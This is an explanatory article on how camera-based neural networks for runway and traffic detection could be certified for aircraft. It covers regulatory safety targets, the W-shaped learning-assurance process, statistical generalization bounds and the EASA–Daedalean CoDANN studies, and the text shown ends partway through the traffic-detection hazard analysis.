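# Camera-based runway and traffic detection as the first candidates for certified neural networks in aircraft

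## What the cameras would do and what certification demands

Camera-based runway and traffic detection uses a camera and a neural network on board an aircraft to find the runway for landing and to spot other aircraft in time to avoid them, two jobs that pilots do by eye. A neural network is a long series of calculations whose constants, called weights or parameters, a computer has adjusted on example data until the outputs are correct. Regulators certify an aircraft and its equipment by finding that the design meets their safety rules, but the rules for software developed around programs that people write line by line. Runway and traffic detection became the main test of whether a neural network can satisfy those rules.

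Much of the evidence comes from four organisations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the European Union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for the United States and also runs the country's air traffic control and navigation aids. Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning, carried out joint studies with both regulators. Airbus, the European aircraft manufacturer, flew its own demonstrations.

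### Finding the runway

In clear weather a pilot can judge the approach by eye, mostly from the outline of the runway in the windscreen. The runway looks long and steep when the aircraft is too high, flatter when it is too low, and tilted when it is off to one side. Many runways also have a row of lights beside them whose mix of red and white shows whether the approach is too high or too low. This method needs no radio, but it fails in fog and low cloud, and it depends on the pilot being alert, unhurried and looking at the right runway.

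The instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft with two radio beams from antennas on the airfield, in place of the view from the cockpit. The localizer beam marks the runway centreline and the glide slope marks the descent path. A receiver shows how far the aircraft is from each, and on the best-equipped runways an autopilot can follow the beams to touchdown. Small airports usually lack the equipment, according to I-Connect007's *'Eyes' for the Autopilot*, an article on a camera-assisted automatic landing by the Technical University of Munich. Snow can also disturb the beams by reflecting them, and airports have to keep vehicles and taxiing aircraft out of "critical areas" near the antennas. Satellite approaches avoid both problems, which the FAA (2025) lists among their advantages.

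Satellite navigation needs no equipment at the airport. GPS alone doesn't measure height accurately enough for a low approach, so in the United States the Wide Area Augmentation System, a network of ground stations and satellites, broadcasts corrections. According to *SatNavNews* (2025), the FAA had published 4,184 LPV approaches, which give vertical as well as sideways guidance. Of these, 1,178 served runways with ILS and about 3,000 served runways without it. The FAA (2026) plans to cut back ILS at smaller airports where most aircraft can fly LPV approaches.

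*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports on a joint project between the FAA and Daedalean. It states that general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) has no available instrument to assist in landing, which overstates the gap given how many LPV approaches exist. Its concerns about satellite guidance are sounder. Signals can be jammed or faked, outages occur with and without warning, and the runway coordinates must be very precise. The FAA is strengthening its network of ground-based distance-measuring beacons as a fallback for outages. On most ILS and LPV approaches, the pilot must still see the runway or its lights by a set height, often 200 feet, or climb away.

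A camera system would give the same kind of output as an ILS. The network finds the runway in the image and extracts its outline. Ordinary geometry then converts the outline into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway (its pose) and its deviation from the chosen descent path. The system does not rely on ground equipment or satellites, so GPS jamming does not affect it, but fog does. Daedalean restricted its system to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, so it offered a second source of guidance only when the pilot could already see.

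### Avoiding other aircraft

The oldest protection against collision is for pilots to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them, and they are still required to do so whenever the weather allows. People are not very good at this. An aircraft on a collision course stays at the same point in the windscreen, so no movement catches the eye, and it may remain a speck until the last seconds. Wings, struts and door posts also hide parts of the sky. Controllers use radar to keep many flights apart, but far from all.

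Electronic warnings rely on equipment in the other aircraft. A transponder is a radio that answers an interrogating signal with a code and, usually, the aircraft's altitude. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry, interrogates nearby transponders, uses the delay of each reply to compute distance, and displays an instruction to climb or descend if a collision threatens. In a newer system, ADS-B, aircraft broadcast their position about once a second to anyone with a receiver. That position normally comes from satellite navigation, so satellite navigation outages also disrupt ADS-B.

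Neither system detects an aircraft that transmits no signal. This non-cooperative traffic includes many gliders, balloons and small drones, some old aircraft without an electrical system, and any aircraft whose transponder has failed. A camera does not need a signal from them. The network would put a box around each aircraft in the image, and conventional software would link the boxes from successive images into a track. The direction to an aircraft is easy to determine this way, but its distance is harder because a small aircraft nearby and a large one far away can cover the same few pixels.

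### Failure conditions and their targets

Regulators publish circulars that recognise certain methods as acceptable, but they do not dictate working methods. Industry bodies write the detailed standards, and each applicant agrees with the regulator on which ones to use (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*).

The applicant begins by listing the aircraft's functions and the ways each can fail. Landing guidance, for example, could disappear with a warning, disappear without one, or be present but wrong. The applicant grades each of these failure conditions by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade determines the probability target, which is the average number of times per flight hour that the condition may occur. It also determines the design assurance level (DAL), from A (the strictest) to E, which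 sets how rigorously engineers must develop any component that can contribute to the failure.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the targets for large aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) gives looser targets for small aircraft, which it divides into four classes. The table compares large aircraft with the lightest class, typically aircraft with a single piston engine and a weight of at most 6,000 pounds. The letters in the table are the usual assurance levels for a primary system.

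| Grade | Typical effect | Large aircraft | Lightest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁴, C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; crew may be unable to do their tasks properly | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁵, C |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, A | 10⁻⁶, C |

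A target of 10⁻⁹ allows one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can't demonstrate that in flight, so they calculate it from the failure rates of separate parts, arguing that several independent parts would have to fail together. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and tells applicants to assume that any single element will fail, however improbable that is. A strict reading of this rule counts against any design in which one wrong output from one network could crash the aircraft, no matter how accurate the network is. The agency also treats the numbers as an aid to engineering judgement, so meeting them is not enough for approval.

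The small-aircraft figure has a simple derivation, which the FAA sets out. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁵ per hour. The agency assumed some ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and shared the allowance equally among them:

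10⁻⁴ × 1/10 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition.

So the target is a judgement, based on old accident records, about which risks were already tolerable. Heavier aircraft had fewer fatal accidents, so their targets are stricter.

### From requirement to code

Probability targets suit hardware, which breaks at rates engineers can measure. Conventional software does not wear out. A faulty line gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same inputs, so there is no sensible way to assign it a failure rate. Regulators therefore ask for a disciplined process for writing and checking software, and the assurance level determines how strict that process must be.

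The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, from the American industry body RTCA. Developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. The standard centers on traceability. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can implement them directly, then link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines, and the test results. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, and remove or justify any code that serves none. Tests must exercise every statement in the program at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome.

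A conventional software requirement is easy to trace to code and test. For example, if the system must show a warning when the aircraft is more than a given amount below the descent path, a programmer writes a comparison between two numbers, a reviewer identifies the line of code that implements the requirement, and a tester tries values on either side of the limit.

Detecting a runway in an image is hard to specify as hand-written rules. The rules might look for two long edges converging towards the horizon, with grey between them and white stripes at the near end. But a wet runway reflects the sky, trees can hide a corner, and a straight motorway also fits the description. In *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, engineers at Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley, judged hand-made methods of this kind too brittle for unconstrained settings.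 Balduzzi and colleagues say that people can write such a program, but that it falls far short of the accuracy needed.

So the developers use supervised learning. They collect images, and people mark the runway in each. A true function f assigns the correct answer f(x) to every image x, and training searches for weights that make the network's output f̂(x) agree with f(x) on the collected examples. The function f is the complete requirement, but nobody writes it down, and the developers have only samples of it.

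The code that remains repeats a few kinds of arithmetic many times. Each line can be traced only to requirements about arithmetic, not runways, because the same code with different weights would detect aircraft or other objects. A single test photograph runs nearly every statement in the program, so full structural coverage takes almost no testing to reach and is almost worthless as evidence.

Durand and colleagues explain why tracing requirements to weights instead of lines of code does not work either. A model often has millions of weights, and which of them matter changes with the image, so nobody can isolate the effect of one. Training sets their values from examples, whereas an engineer can derive the constants of a conventional controller from physics or from a requirement. The network's intermediate layers also build representations of the image that people cannot interpret. Without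 knowing what a weight is for, nobody can trace it back to a requirement or show by inspection that the network contains no unwanted behaviour.

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) trace the problem to the standards' assumption that a human designed the system and intended what it does. In a learned system, the data specify the behaviour. If the requirement covers light rain, the developers need correctly labelled images taken in light rain and must show that they have enough. The W-shaped process, which EASA and Daedalean proposed, adds development steps for this work.

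There is less agreement on whether anyone must also examine the network's internal workings. Durand and colleagues would not require it. They treat the network much as engineers treat hardware, testing it across the whole range of stated conditions, estimating its probability of failure, and comparing that with the target. EASA, in the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, wants the "black box" opened as far as practicable and calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system.

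Closed-box testing looks workable when the permitted failure rate is relatively high. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 approaches takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, which requires many images but not an unreasonable number. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, so counting failures cannot be sufficient evidence on its own for a target that strict.

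### Data sets and kinds of error

A count of failures is informative only if the images are new to the network. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets, as Balduzzi and colleagues describe. They use the training data to fit the weights and the validation data to compare candidate models, and they set the test data aside until they have chosen one model. The validation data cannot replace the test data, because the candidate that scores best out of fifty on the same images does so partly by luck. Durand and colleagues would give the test data to a separate quality or certification team, so that the developers never see them.

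A network that has memorised its training images and does badly on others has overfitted. Generalization is the reverse quality, a close match between performance on unseen data and performance on the data used in development. The usual measure is the gap

E_out − E_in,

where E_in is the average error on the training images and E_out is the expected error over all the images that could occur within the operating conditions, the stated ranges of distance, angle, light, weather and so on. No one can measure E_out directly. Statistical theory can put a limit on the gap, and the limit tightens as the training set grows, provided that the training images are a fair sample of what the camera will record in service. The proviso is the hard part. Ten thousand summer approaches to Swiss airfields would be poor evidence about a runway under snow.

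Detectors make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to report a runway or aircraft that is there. A false positive is a report of one that isn't, such as when the system marks a taxiway as a runway or a speck of dirt on the lens as traffic. A detector normally gives each candidate a confidence score and reports those that score above a threshold chosen by the developers. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

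Failing to detect a runway and detecting it in the wrong place need not receive the same hazard grade. In an illustrative hazard table, Durand and colleagues class "runway not detected" as major and allow it a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which is not directly comparable with the FAA's figures per flight hour. Their table omits a runway detected in the wrong place, which could well be the worse error because a pilot who gets no guidance at least knows to look elsewhere. A relevant rule in the FAA's guidance for small aircraft is that no probable failure should produce a "safe" indication of an "unsafe" condition.

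### EASA's levels of AI application

How bad an error is also depends on what happens to the output. EASA sorts AI applications by the division of authority between the system and the person using it:

- **Level 1, assistance to the human.** The person takes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A covers systems that augment what the person perceives or knows, and Level 1B those that help in choosing a decision or action.
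- **Level 2, human-AI teaming.** The system may select and carry out actions automatically, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 2A covers cooperation and Level 2B collaboration.
- **Level 3, advanced automation.** The system has full authority to decide and act. At Level 3A a person monitors it remotely, and at Level 3B no one does.

By September 2026, EASA (2026) was also describing a Level 0, for automation that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. EASA (2026) published detailed guidance for Level 3 in June 2026 as a draft for comment.

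The same camera can fall under different levels depending on how its output is used. If it drives a display for a pilot who keeps looking outside and makes the decisions, the use is called pilot advisory. EASA's first guidance placed Daedalean's landing system at Level 1A for this reason. If the output goes straight to a flight computer with no pilot to check it, the use is called full autonomy, and the system belongs at Level 3.

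An AI level describes who has authority, while a design assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do, so a system that only advises can still need strict assurance if bad advice could lead a crew to fly into the ground. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components stay below assurance levels A and B. On a large aircraft, this limit normally rules out a network whose own failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA's table for the lightest aircraft never goes above level C, even for catastrophic failures, although EASA did not write its limit with that table in mind.

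## The first EASA–Daedalean study: landing guidance analysed on paper

EASA and Daedalean ran their first joint study from July 2019 to March 2020. EASA published 104 of the 135 pages of their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN I). The two organisations worked under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which gives a company access to EASA's specialists and the agency an early look at technology it may later have to certify. They examined what difficulties neural networks raise in safety-critical uses on board aircraft, and how far existing standards could deal with them.

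EASA and Daedalean went through the guidance for developing aircraft systems and software, looked for places where it doesn't fit a learned function, and proposed new activities to fill the gaps. Daedalean's landing guidance system was the running example, although most of the discussion applies to any supervised learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current edition of the follow-up report, lists three main outcomes of the first study: the W-shaped process, an investigation of generalization, and a way to account for neural networks in a safety assessment. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), a press release about the follow-up, the first study had found neural networks feasible in safety-critical applications. That conclusion depends on several premises, and most of the W-shaped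 process is meant to make them true.

### The landing system

In the landing system, the neural network only analyses the image, and conventional software computes the guidance and smooths it over time. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the version that flew in 2021, which divided the work the same way but used two networks. One network found runways in the full image. Once the system had locked on to a runway, a second network measured the runway's geometry in a smaller image cropped around it. The software estimated the uncertainty of each position and deviation it computed. A separate monitor checked for images unlike those the system was developed for.

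A runway's outline alone isn't enough to determine its distance, because a wide runway far away can look the same as a narrow one close by. The 2021 system therefore looked up each runway's width and slope in an onboard database. A wrong entry would produce wrong guidance even if the network made no errors. But aviation already has a standard for such data, and the study also borrowed from it for the training images.

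In this design the network is a sensor. A pilot or a flight plan selects the runway, and the network does not decide whether to land. This makes assurance easier, because a person can mark the correct answer on every image. Correct answers would be much harder to define for a network that decided when to abandon a landing.

### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers usually follow a V-shaped process. Going down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for its systems, then for individual pieces of hardware and software. They build those pieces at the bottom, then verify each level against its requirements as they go up the right side.

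Engineers build a neural network twice. They first train a model on a development machine, then rebuild it to run on the aircraft. The W-shaped process gives each build its own descent and its own verification. It supports what EASA and Daedalean called "learning assurance", the planned activities meant to show that a trained model will perform as required on data it has not seen. Balduzzi and colleagues give the fullest short account, which combines the first study with its successor and with EASA's 2021 guidance.

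The process begins with *requirements management*, for which existing guidance is largely adequate. Engineers allocate some of the landing system's requirements to the learned component, such as how accurately it must locate the runway and at what distances.

*Data management* comes next. It fills the largest gap, because DO-178C has no objectives for examples that take the place of a written specification. The developers describe the operating conditions and justify that description, assemble separate training, validation and test sets, and provide a method for checking whether a new image belongs to those conditions. The study adapted the quality requirements of DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical databases. Accuracy now means that errors in collecting and labelling the images should be small and average out to zero. Completeness means having enough images, sampled independently from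 the operating conditions. The requirements on resolution, traceability, assurance level, timeliness and format carry over unchanged.

The requirement that labelling errors average out to zero is important. If everyone who marks runway corners places them slightly too far out, the network will learn to do the same, and it will still score very well in testing because the test labels contain the same error.

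In *learning process management*, the developers plan the training before it starts. They choose the measures of performance and their target values, the network designs to try, the training settings, and the hardware and software to train on. DO-178C requires plans and coding standards, but these training choices shape the learned function more than any line of code does. The performance measure must also relate to the safety of the landing. A one-pixel error shifts the computed position much more far from the runway than close to it, so the average error in pixels could be a poor guide to safety. The developers may add altered copies of real images to the data, such as brightened ones, but each copy should be an image that the camera could record within the operating conditions. Otherwise, they must address the difference in some other way.

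*Model training* produces a candidate network and a record of how it was developed. The developers must show that no test image entered the training or validation data, that the performance targets stayed the same throughout, and that each experiment had a stated purpose. They must also be able to reproduce the training. This record replaces source code review but is weaker evidence, because a team can keep faultless records and still train a bad network.

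*Learning process verification* is at the middle peak of the W. The developers run the chosen network on the test set and compare its errors with those on the training and validation data. They look for patterns in the failures, check whether small changes to an image cause large changes in the output, and pass the results to the safety assessment. This step fills the gap left by structural coverage. Cima and colleagues call CoDANN I's wording on this step "somewhat misleading" and clarify that the repeated cycle of training and validation happens earlier, without the test set.

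In *model implementation*, engineers then move the network to the aircraft's computer. They may store its weights with fewer digits (quantization) or remove weights that contribute little (pruning). They may also run it on specialised chips instead of the graphics processors used for training. The existing hardware and software standards cover much of this work, but they don't address whether the altered network makes the same mistakes at the same rate as the original.

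*Inference model verification and integration* answers that question. Engineers repeat the performance tests on the converted network, measure its speed and memory use, and examine how its errors pass through the filtering software. Without this step, the evidence from the test set would apply only to the network before conversion, which is not the version that flies. CoDANN I covered this step only briefly. According to Cima and colleagues, it treated performance guarantees mostly separately from the machines used to train and run the network, and left those machines to the second study.

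*Independent data and learning verification*, which CoDANN I called data verification, is the last new step. Reviewers check that the developers kept the test set out of training, that the data match the requirements, and that nobody has overlooked a difference between the trained network and the installed one. Conventional *requirements verification* then completes the W.

Developers may return to an earlier step, for example to collect more images of rain and retrain a network that does badly in it. But a team that studies its test failures, retrains to fix them and then reuses the same test images is using the test set as a second validation set. Balduzzi and colleagues ask developers to assess how each return to an earlier step affects the guarantees. The best remedy is a fresh test set, which may be expensive.

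### The assurance argument

The case for trusting a network that has come through this process can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developers have correctly identified the operating conditions.
2. The images used in development and the images recorded in service are independent samples from those conditions.
3. The measured error plus a margin is an upper limit on the expected error in service.
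4. Filtering and monitoring handle the errors that remain.
5. The system therefore meets its safety target.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network's weights, but it relies on a good deal of knowledge about the world outside the aircraft.

### Identifying the operating conditions

Balduzzi and colleagues limit the operating conditions of the 2021 landing system to distances between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, visibility of at least 4 km and a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, with further limits on the aircraft's angles. Engineers can check these numerical limits, but the conditions also include a "fairly maintained" runway with clearly visible markings, and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a worn runway qualifies.

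The list also leaves things out. It has no entry for water on the runway or insects on the lens, though either might matter more to the network than the aircraft's roll angle. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest collecting a large number of unlabelled images as well, then using an algorithm to find the main ways in which they differ. This may reveal conditions that nobody thought to list, but the results are harder to interpret, and the algorithm can't learn about conditions in which nobody collected images.

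The mathematics requires a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of image occurs, so even a perfect list of ranges would not be enough. For example, the limit on the sun's height does not determine how many landings will take place with the sun at six degrees, straight ahead, over a wet runway. Developers could estimate this from flight records and weather data, but they would also have to justify the estimate, and it would change whenever the system's customers changed.

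As a check, a separate team ideally builds the test set from the written requirements alone. If the requirements are ambiguous, the two teams may read them differently, which may lower the network's test score. The check works less well when both teams overlook the same things, for example because everyone involved flies in Switzerland.

This premise is still the weakest of the four. Six years after EASA and Daedalean published their study, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) treats defining the operating conditions and tracing them to the network as a key open challenge.

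### Independent samples

Two images are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other beyond what the operating conditions already give. Successive images from a video are far from independent because they show the same runway, under the same sun, through the same lens, from almost the same place.

The flying time needed depends heavily on whether each image or each approach counts as an independent sample. An aircraft flying at 70 knots covers the stretch from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles in about 87 seconds. A camera taking ten pictures a second would record some 870 images in that time, so 84 approaches would yield more than 72,500 images. If each approach counts as only one independent sample, collecting 72,500 samples takes 72,500 approaches, or 7,250 hours of flying at ten approaches an hour. The number of approaches actually needed lies between these two figures and depends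 on how quickly the network's errors change along an approach, which only measurements can establish.

Images from separate landing approaches can still be too similar if they show the same runway. If the training and test sets both contain the runway at Buochs in Switzerland, a good score may partly reflect what the network learned about its surroundings in training. Dividing the data by runway instead of by image gives a fairer test of performance on new runways. But then the number of independent samples may be closer to the number of runways, and collecting data from 72,500 runways isn't feasible.

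Developers want plenty of images of rare and difficult conditions to train a robust network, but to estimate its average error in service, they need those conditions to be as rare in the test set as they are in reality. They can do both by weighting the test results, provided they know the true frequencies, so this premise again depends on the probability distribution.

The premise also applies to images captured after the system enters service. A new camera, a repainted runway or ten years of scratches on the window could make these images differ from those used in development, and no test set can rule this out. The study proposed monitoring the images in flight and warning when they look unfamiliar, but left most of this subject to its successor.

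### From measured error to expected error

If the earlier premises hold, statistics can connect the error that developers measure with the error to expect in service. Balduzzi and colleagues give the typical form of the guarantee:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here E_out − E_in is the gap between expected and training error, and ε is the margin allowed for it. The number δ is the accepted chance that the collected images happened to be so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false. This chance applies once, to the whole set of images, so δ is not a failure rate per flight. Even if δ is only one in a million, an unrepresentative set would give every aircraft with that network a higher error than promised on all its flights.

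The calculation is simplest for a finished network and a test set that played no part in its development. Suppose the error on each image gets a score from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives

P(|E_out − E_test| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where E_test is the average error on the test set and n is the number of independent test images. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

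n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose an image scores 1 if any corner of the detected runway is too far from its true position, and 0 otherwise. The developers want a margin of 0.01 and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. They need

n = ln(2,000,000) / (2 × 0.01²) = 14.51 / 0.0002 ≈ 72,500 images.

If the network fails on 2% of the test images, its expected failure rate in service is between 1% and 3%, at the chosen confidence. Raising the confidence takes few extra images, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. But the number of images, n, grows with the square of 1/ε, so a margin ε of 0.0001 needs about 725 million images.

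That figure is somewhat pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors between 0 and 1, including the worst case. If the network makes no errors on the test set, about 138,000 independent images are enough to show, with the same confidence, that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. A single failure raises the number of images needed. This result is useful if the network is nearly perfect on individual images, but much less so if it relies on later filtering to remove frequent small errors.

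Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to training data, because it assumes that the network was chosen before the images were sampled, whereas training chooses the weights to suit the images. The simplest way to allow for this is to make the guarantee hold for every network that training could have produced. With M possible networks, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2M/δ). Fifty candidates, all fixed in advance, raise the requirement from 72,500 images to about 92,000, which is tolerable. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, which would require about 111 billion images.

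Learning theory has more refined measures of a network's complexity, but they haven't solved the problem. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020), which appeared in the same month as CoDANN I, reports that the traditional bounds don't work for deep networks because these can represent so many different functions. Yet the same networks often generalize very well. Newer measures, based on how little the error changes when the weights are perturbed, looked more promising at the time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA, in its later guidance, also considers such bounds often too loose for large networks without unreasonable amounts of training data. The paper's own solution is to check a network on every possible input, which works when the inputs are a few numbers in fixed steps, but a camera can produce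 far too many different images for that.

The inequality is true, but for a large network, the version based on training data usually gives a margin too wide to be useful. In theory, with enough data, developers can bring performance on unseen data as close as they like to performance in development, but the amount of data required is often impractical. A practical argument therefore has to rest mainly on the test set, which is why the W-shaped process protects it so carefully.

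### Averages and weak spots

Both versions of the guarantee concern the average error over all operating conditions, which can be low even if the network always fails in some of them. Suppose low sun ahead of the aircraft appears in 1% of images, and the network fails on all of those and no others. Its expected error is then 0.01. Testing may measure this error accurately and the guarantee would hold, but a pilot landing towards a low sun would get wrong guidance throughout the approach.

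The average error also depends on the operator. If an operator has a west-facing runway and busy evenings, low sun might account for 20% of its images, and the same network would then have an average error of 0.2. This could happen even if the operator stayed within every published limit. It wouldn't contradict the guarantee, which never applied to that mixture of conditions.

Developers could instead ask for a separate guarantee in each kind of condition. This is the right idea, but the number of images required grows quickly. Dividing ten conditions, such as distance, roll and visibility, into three ranges each gives 59,049 combinations. At 72,500 images per combination, developers would need more than four billion images. They can merge combinations if they believe the differences don't matter, but they then need evidence for that belief, which the inequality doesn't provide.

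The less mathematical parts of the W-shaped process are most useful here. Searching the test failures for patterns might well uncover the problem with low sun, because 725 failures out of 72,500 images would all show the same glare. A weak spot that affects one image in a million would probably not appear in the test set. To find weak spots that rare, developers depend on engineering judgement about what might confuse the network, and then deliberately try to photograph it.

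### Filtering, monitoring and the safety target

No camera network is right on every image, so the system needs a way to handle the remaining errors. A filter compares each new estimate with recent ones and with how an aircraft can move. If the runway appears to jump 200 metres sideways for a tenth of a second, the filter can ignore the jump.

The benefit depends on how the errors are distributed. A failure rate of 2% could mean one bad image every five seconds on average, scattered at random, and a simple filter would remove nearly all of them. It could also mean that one approach in fifty is wrong from beginning to end. The successive estimates would then agree with one another and form a smooth, plausible path, so the filter would pass the error on. The average error is the same in both cases, so the inequality can't distinguish between them.

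Monitoring is supposed to catch the long failures by detecting that the images are unusual. But monitors also make errors, and some images that cause the network to fail may look ordinary, such as a motorway in certain sunlight. Measuring how reliably monitoring catches these failures requires data from a working system on how the network, filter and monitor behave together. Cima and colleagues say that CoDANN I discussed monitoring and filtering, but that both were important enough to deserve further work in the second study.

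The inequality also limits the average error per image, while the safety target limits how often a failure condition, such as misleading guidance without a warning, occurs per flight hour. To convert one into the other, engineers must determine how large an error is dangerous, how long it must last, and how often the monitor misses it. CoDANN I offered a method for this with a realistic example, but in March 2020 the premises were too unsettled to support a conclusion with a specific number.

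### Analysis without test flights

Some of the study's results need no flight tests. Reading the standards shows that they make no provision for training data, and a calculation shows that a bound on a large network's training error requires billions of images. The limit on the expected error follows mathematically if the premises are true, so successful landings would not strengthen that step.

The premises are claims about cameras, weather, runways and the people who label images, and they have to be checked against all of these. The study could describe how a team should sample its data, but it couldn't show that a team had done so. The extra steps in the W-shaped process seem well chosen on engineering grounds, since each guards against a recognisable mistake, but the study gave no direct evidence that they make a network safer, because it didn't compare a network developed this way with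 one developed another way.

"Feasible" is therefore a fair description only in a limited sense. EASA and Daedalean found a route to certification that nothing in the existing framework obviously blocks, using a product that Daedalean hoped to sell. EASA was more measured when it published the report, calling it "a first major step" towards defining learning assurance. The agency said that the work had relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case, and planned to generalise it into guidance. The two organisations signed a second contract on 1 July 2020. Daedalean's founder, Luuk van Dijk, promised in the aviation magazine Vertical that this time they would take "a concrete in-flight system through a certification trajectory" to find out which questions were still open.

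## The second EASA–Daedalean study: traffic detection and its hazards

EASA and Daedalean conducted their second study from July 2020 to May 2021. The full report, CoDANN II, has 136 pages (EASA, 2021), but the public version leaves out several sections. Cima and colleagues moved from detecting runways to detecting other aircraft, and chose Daedalean's visual traffic detection system as their example partly because it was complex. They used it to examine subjects that the first study had left open or only begun: unfamiliar images, the reliability of a network's confidence scores, explanations of its output, and how a network fits into a safety assessment.

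Van Dijk promised a path to certification, but the published result is still an analysis on paper. It describes a real product and lists its hazards without giving a figure for how often the network misses an aircraft.

### From an image to a track

The system supplements an aircraft's existing collision-avoidance equipment, such as TCAS. For simplicity, Cima and colleagues consider one forward-facing camera on the nose. It records colour images of 4,290 × 2,800 pixels, about 12 megapixels. Conventional software masks any visible parts of the aircraft itself, adjusts the colours to a standard average and spread, and cuts the image into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. Without overlap, 54 tiles in nine columns and six rows cover the whole image. A real system would probably use more, overlapping tiles, because an aircraft on the edge of a tile would otherwise be split in two.

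Dividing the image into pieces keeps detail that shrinking it would destroy. Suppose three such cameras share a view 220 degrees wide. Each pixel then covers about 0.017 degrees, and an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 11 pixels wide at a distance of 3 km. If that aircraft and the one carrying the cameras are flying straight at each other at 120 knots each, they will meet in about 24 seconds.

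The neural network processes each tile separately and keeps no information from earlier images. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives a confidence for every category: fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft, drone, unknown and "no object". Confidences of 0.45 for fixed-wing, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object mean that an object is very probably there but its type is uncertain, which is good enough for avoiding a collision.

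Conventional software merges overlapping boxes, subtracts the camera's own movement, and passes the boxes to a tracker. A box that fits no existing track starts a tentative one, which the system does not report. If later images contain matching boxes, the tracker confirms the track and sends it to the pilot or the flight computer. When a box is missing, the tracker extrapolates from the object's earlier movement, and it deletes the track if boxes stay missing. About once a second, the system outputs each track's category, size, relative position and estimated time to collision, with their uncertainties. It also outputs a small picture of the object and a flag for whether the position is measured or extrapolated. Position and size are in metres, though the published text does not explain how a single camera would measure distance.

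The tracker removes many errors that last only one image, but waiting for confirmation delays every genuine warning. In the head-on case above, the separation shrinks by 123 metres with each second of delay. Extrapolation lets the tracker continue a track when a detection is missed in one image, but it can also show an aircraft where it no longer is.

### Operating conditions

The system is for daylight, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, in weather clear enough to fly by sight. It covers airspace classes D to G, where controllers do not keep every aircraft apart. The aircraft may pitch up or down by up to 30 degrees and roll by up to 60. It may fly from 300 feet above the ground up to at least 15,000 feet above the ground and 25,000 feet above sea level. The required view is 220 degrees wide and 66 degrees high, far more than one forward camera can provide.

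Below 300 feet the system suppresses its output so that vehicles and parked aircraft do not set off alerts. It therefore gives no help in the last part of an approach, where two aircraft can converge on the same runway.

The published conditions set a minimum detection distance of 10 metres, but not a distance by which the system must have detected an approaching aircraft. The second distance matters more because it determines how much time is left to turn away.

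Cima and colleagues apply the same conditions to pilot advisory and full autonomy use. The cameras, network and sky are identical, so any difference in the hazard assessment comes from the pilot's role.

### The hazard table

The assessment lists 17 failure conditions, 11 for pilot advisory use and six for full autonomy. The table below compares the main ones. A threat is another aircraft on a collision course. Where Cima and colleagues gave one grade for both situations, the table repeats it.

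| Failure | Threat present | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of function, announced | No | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of function, announced | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss of function, unannounced | No | Major | Hazardous |
| Loss of function, unannounced | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, detected | Either | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output, undetected | No | Major | Catastrophic |
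| Wrong output, undetected | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The other five conditions apply only to the advisory use. Alerts that continue below 300 feet are major, because they distract the crew during take-off and landing. A missing or wrong picture of the target is minor, because the crew can do without it. Missing or incorrect traffic data on the display is major, which looks too lenient. If the display omits a real threat, the pilot is in the same position as after an unannounced loss of the whole system, which is hazardous in the table.

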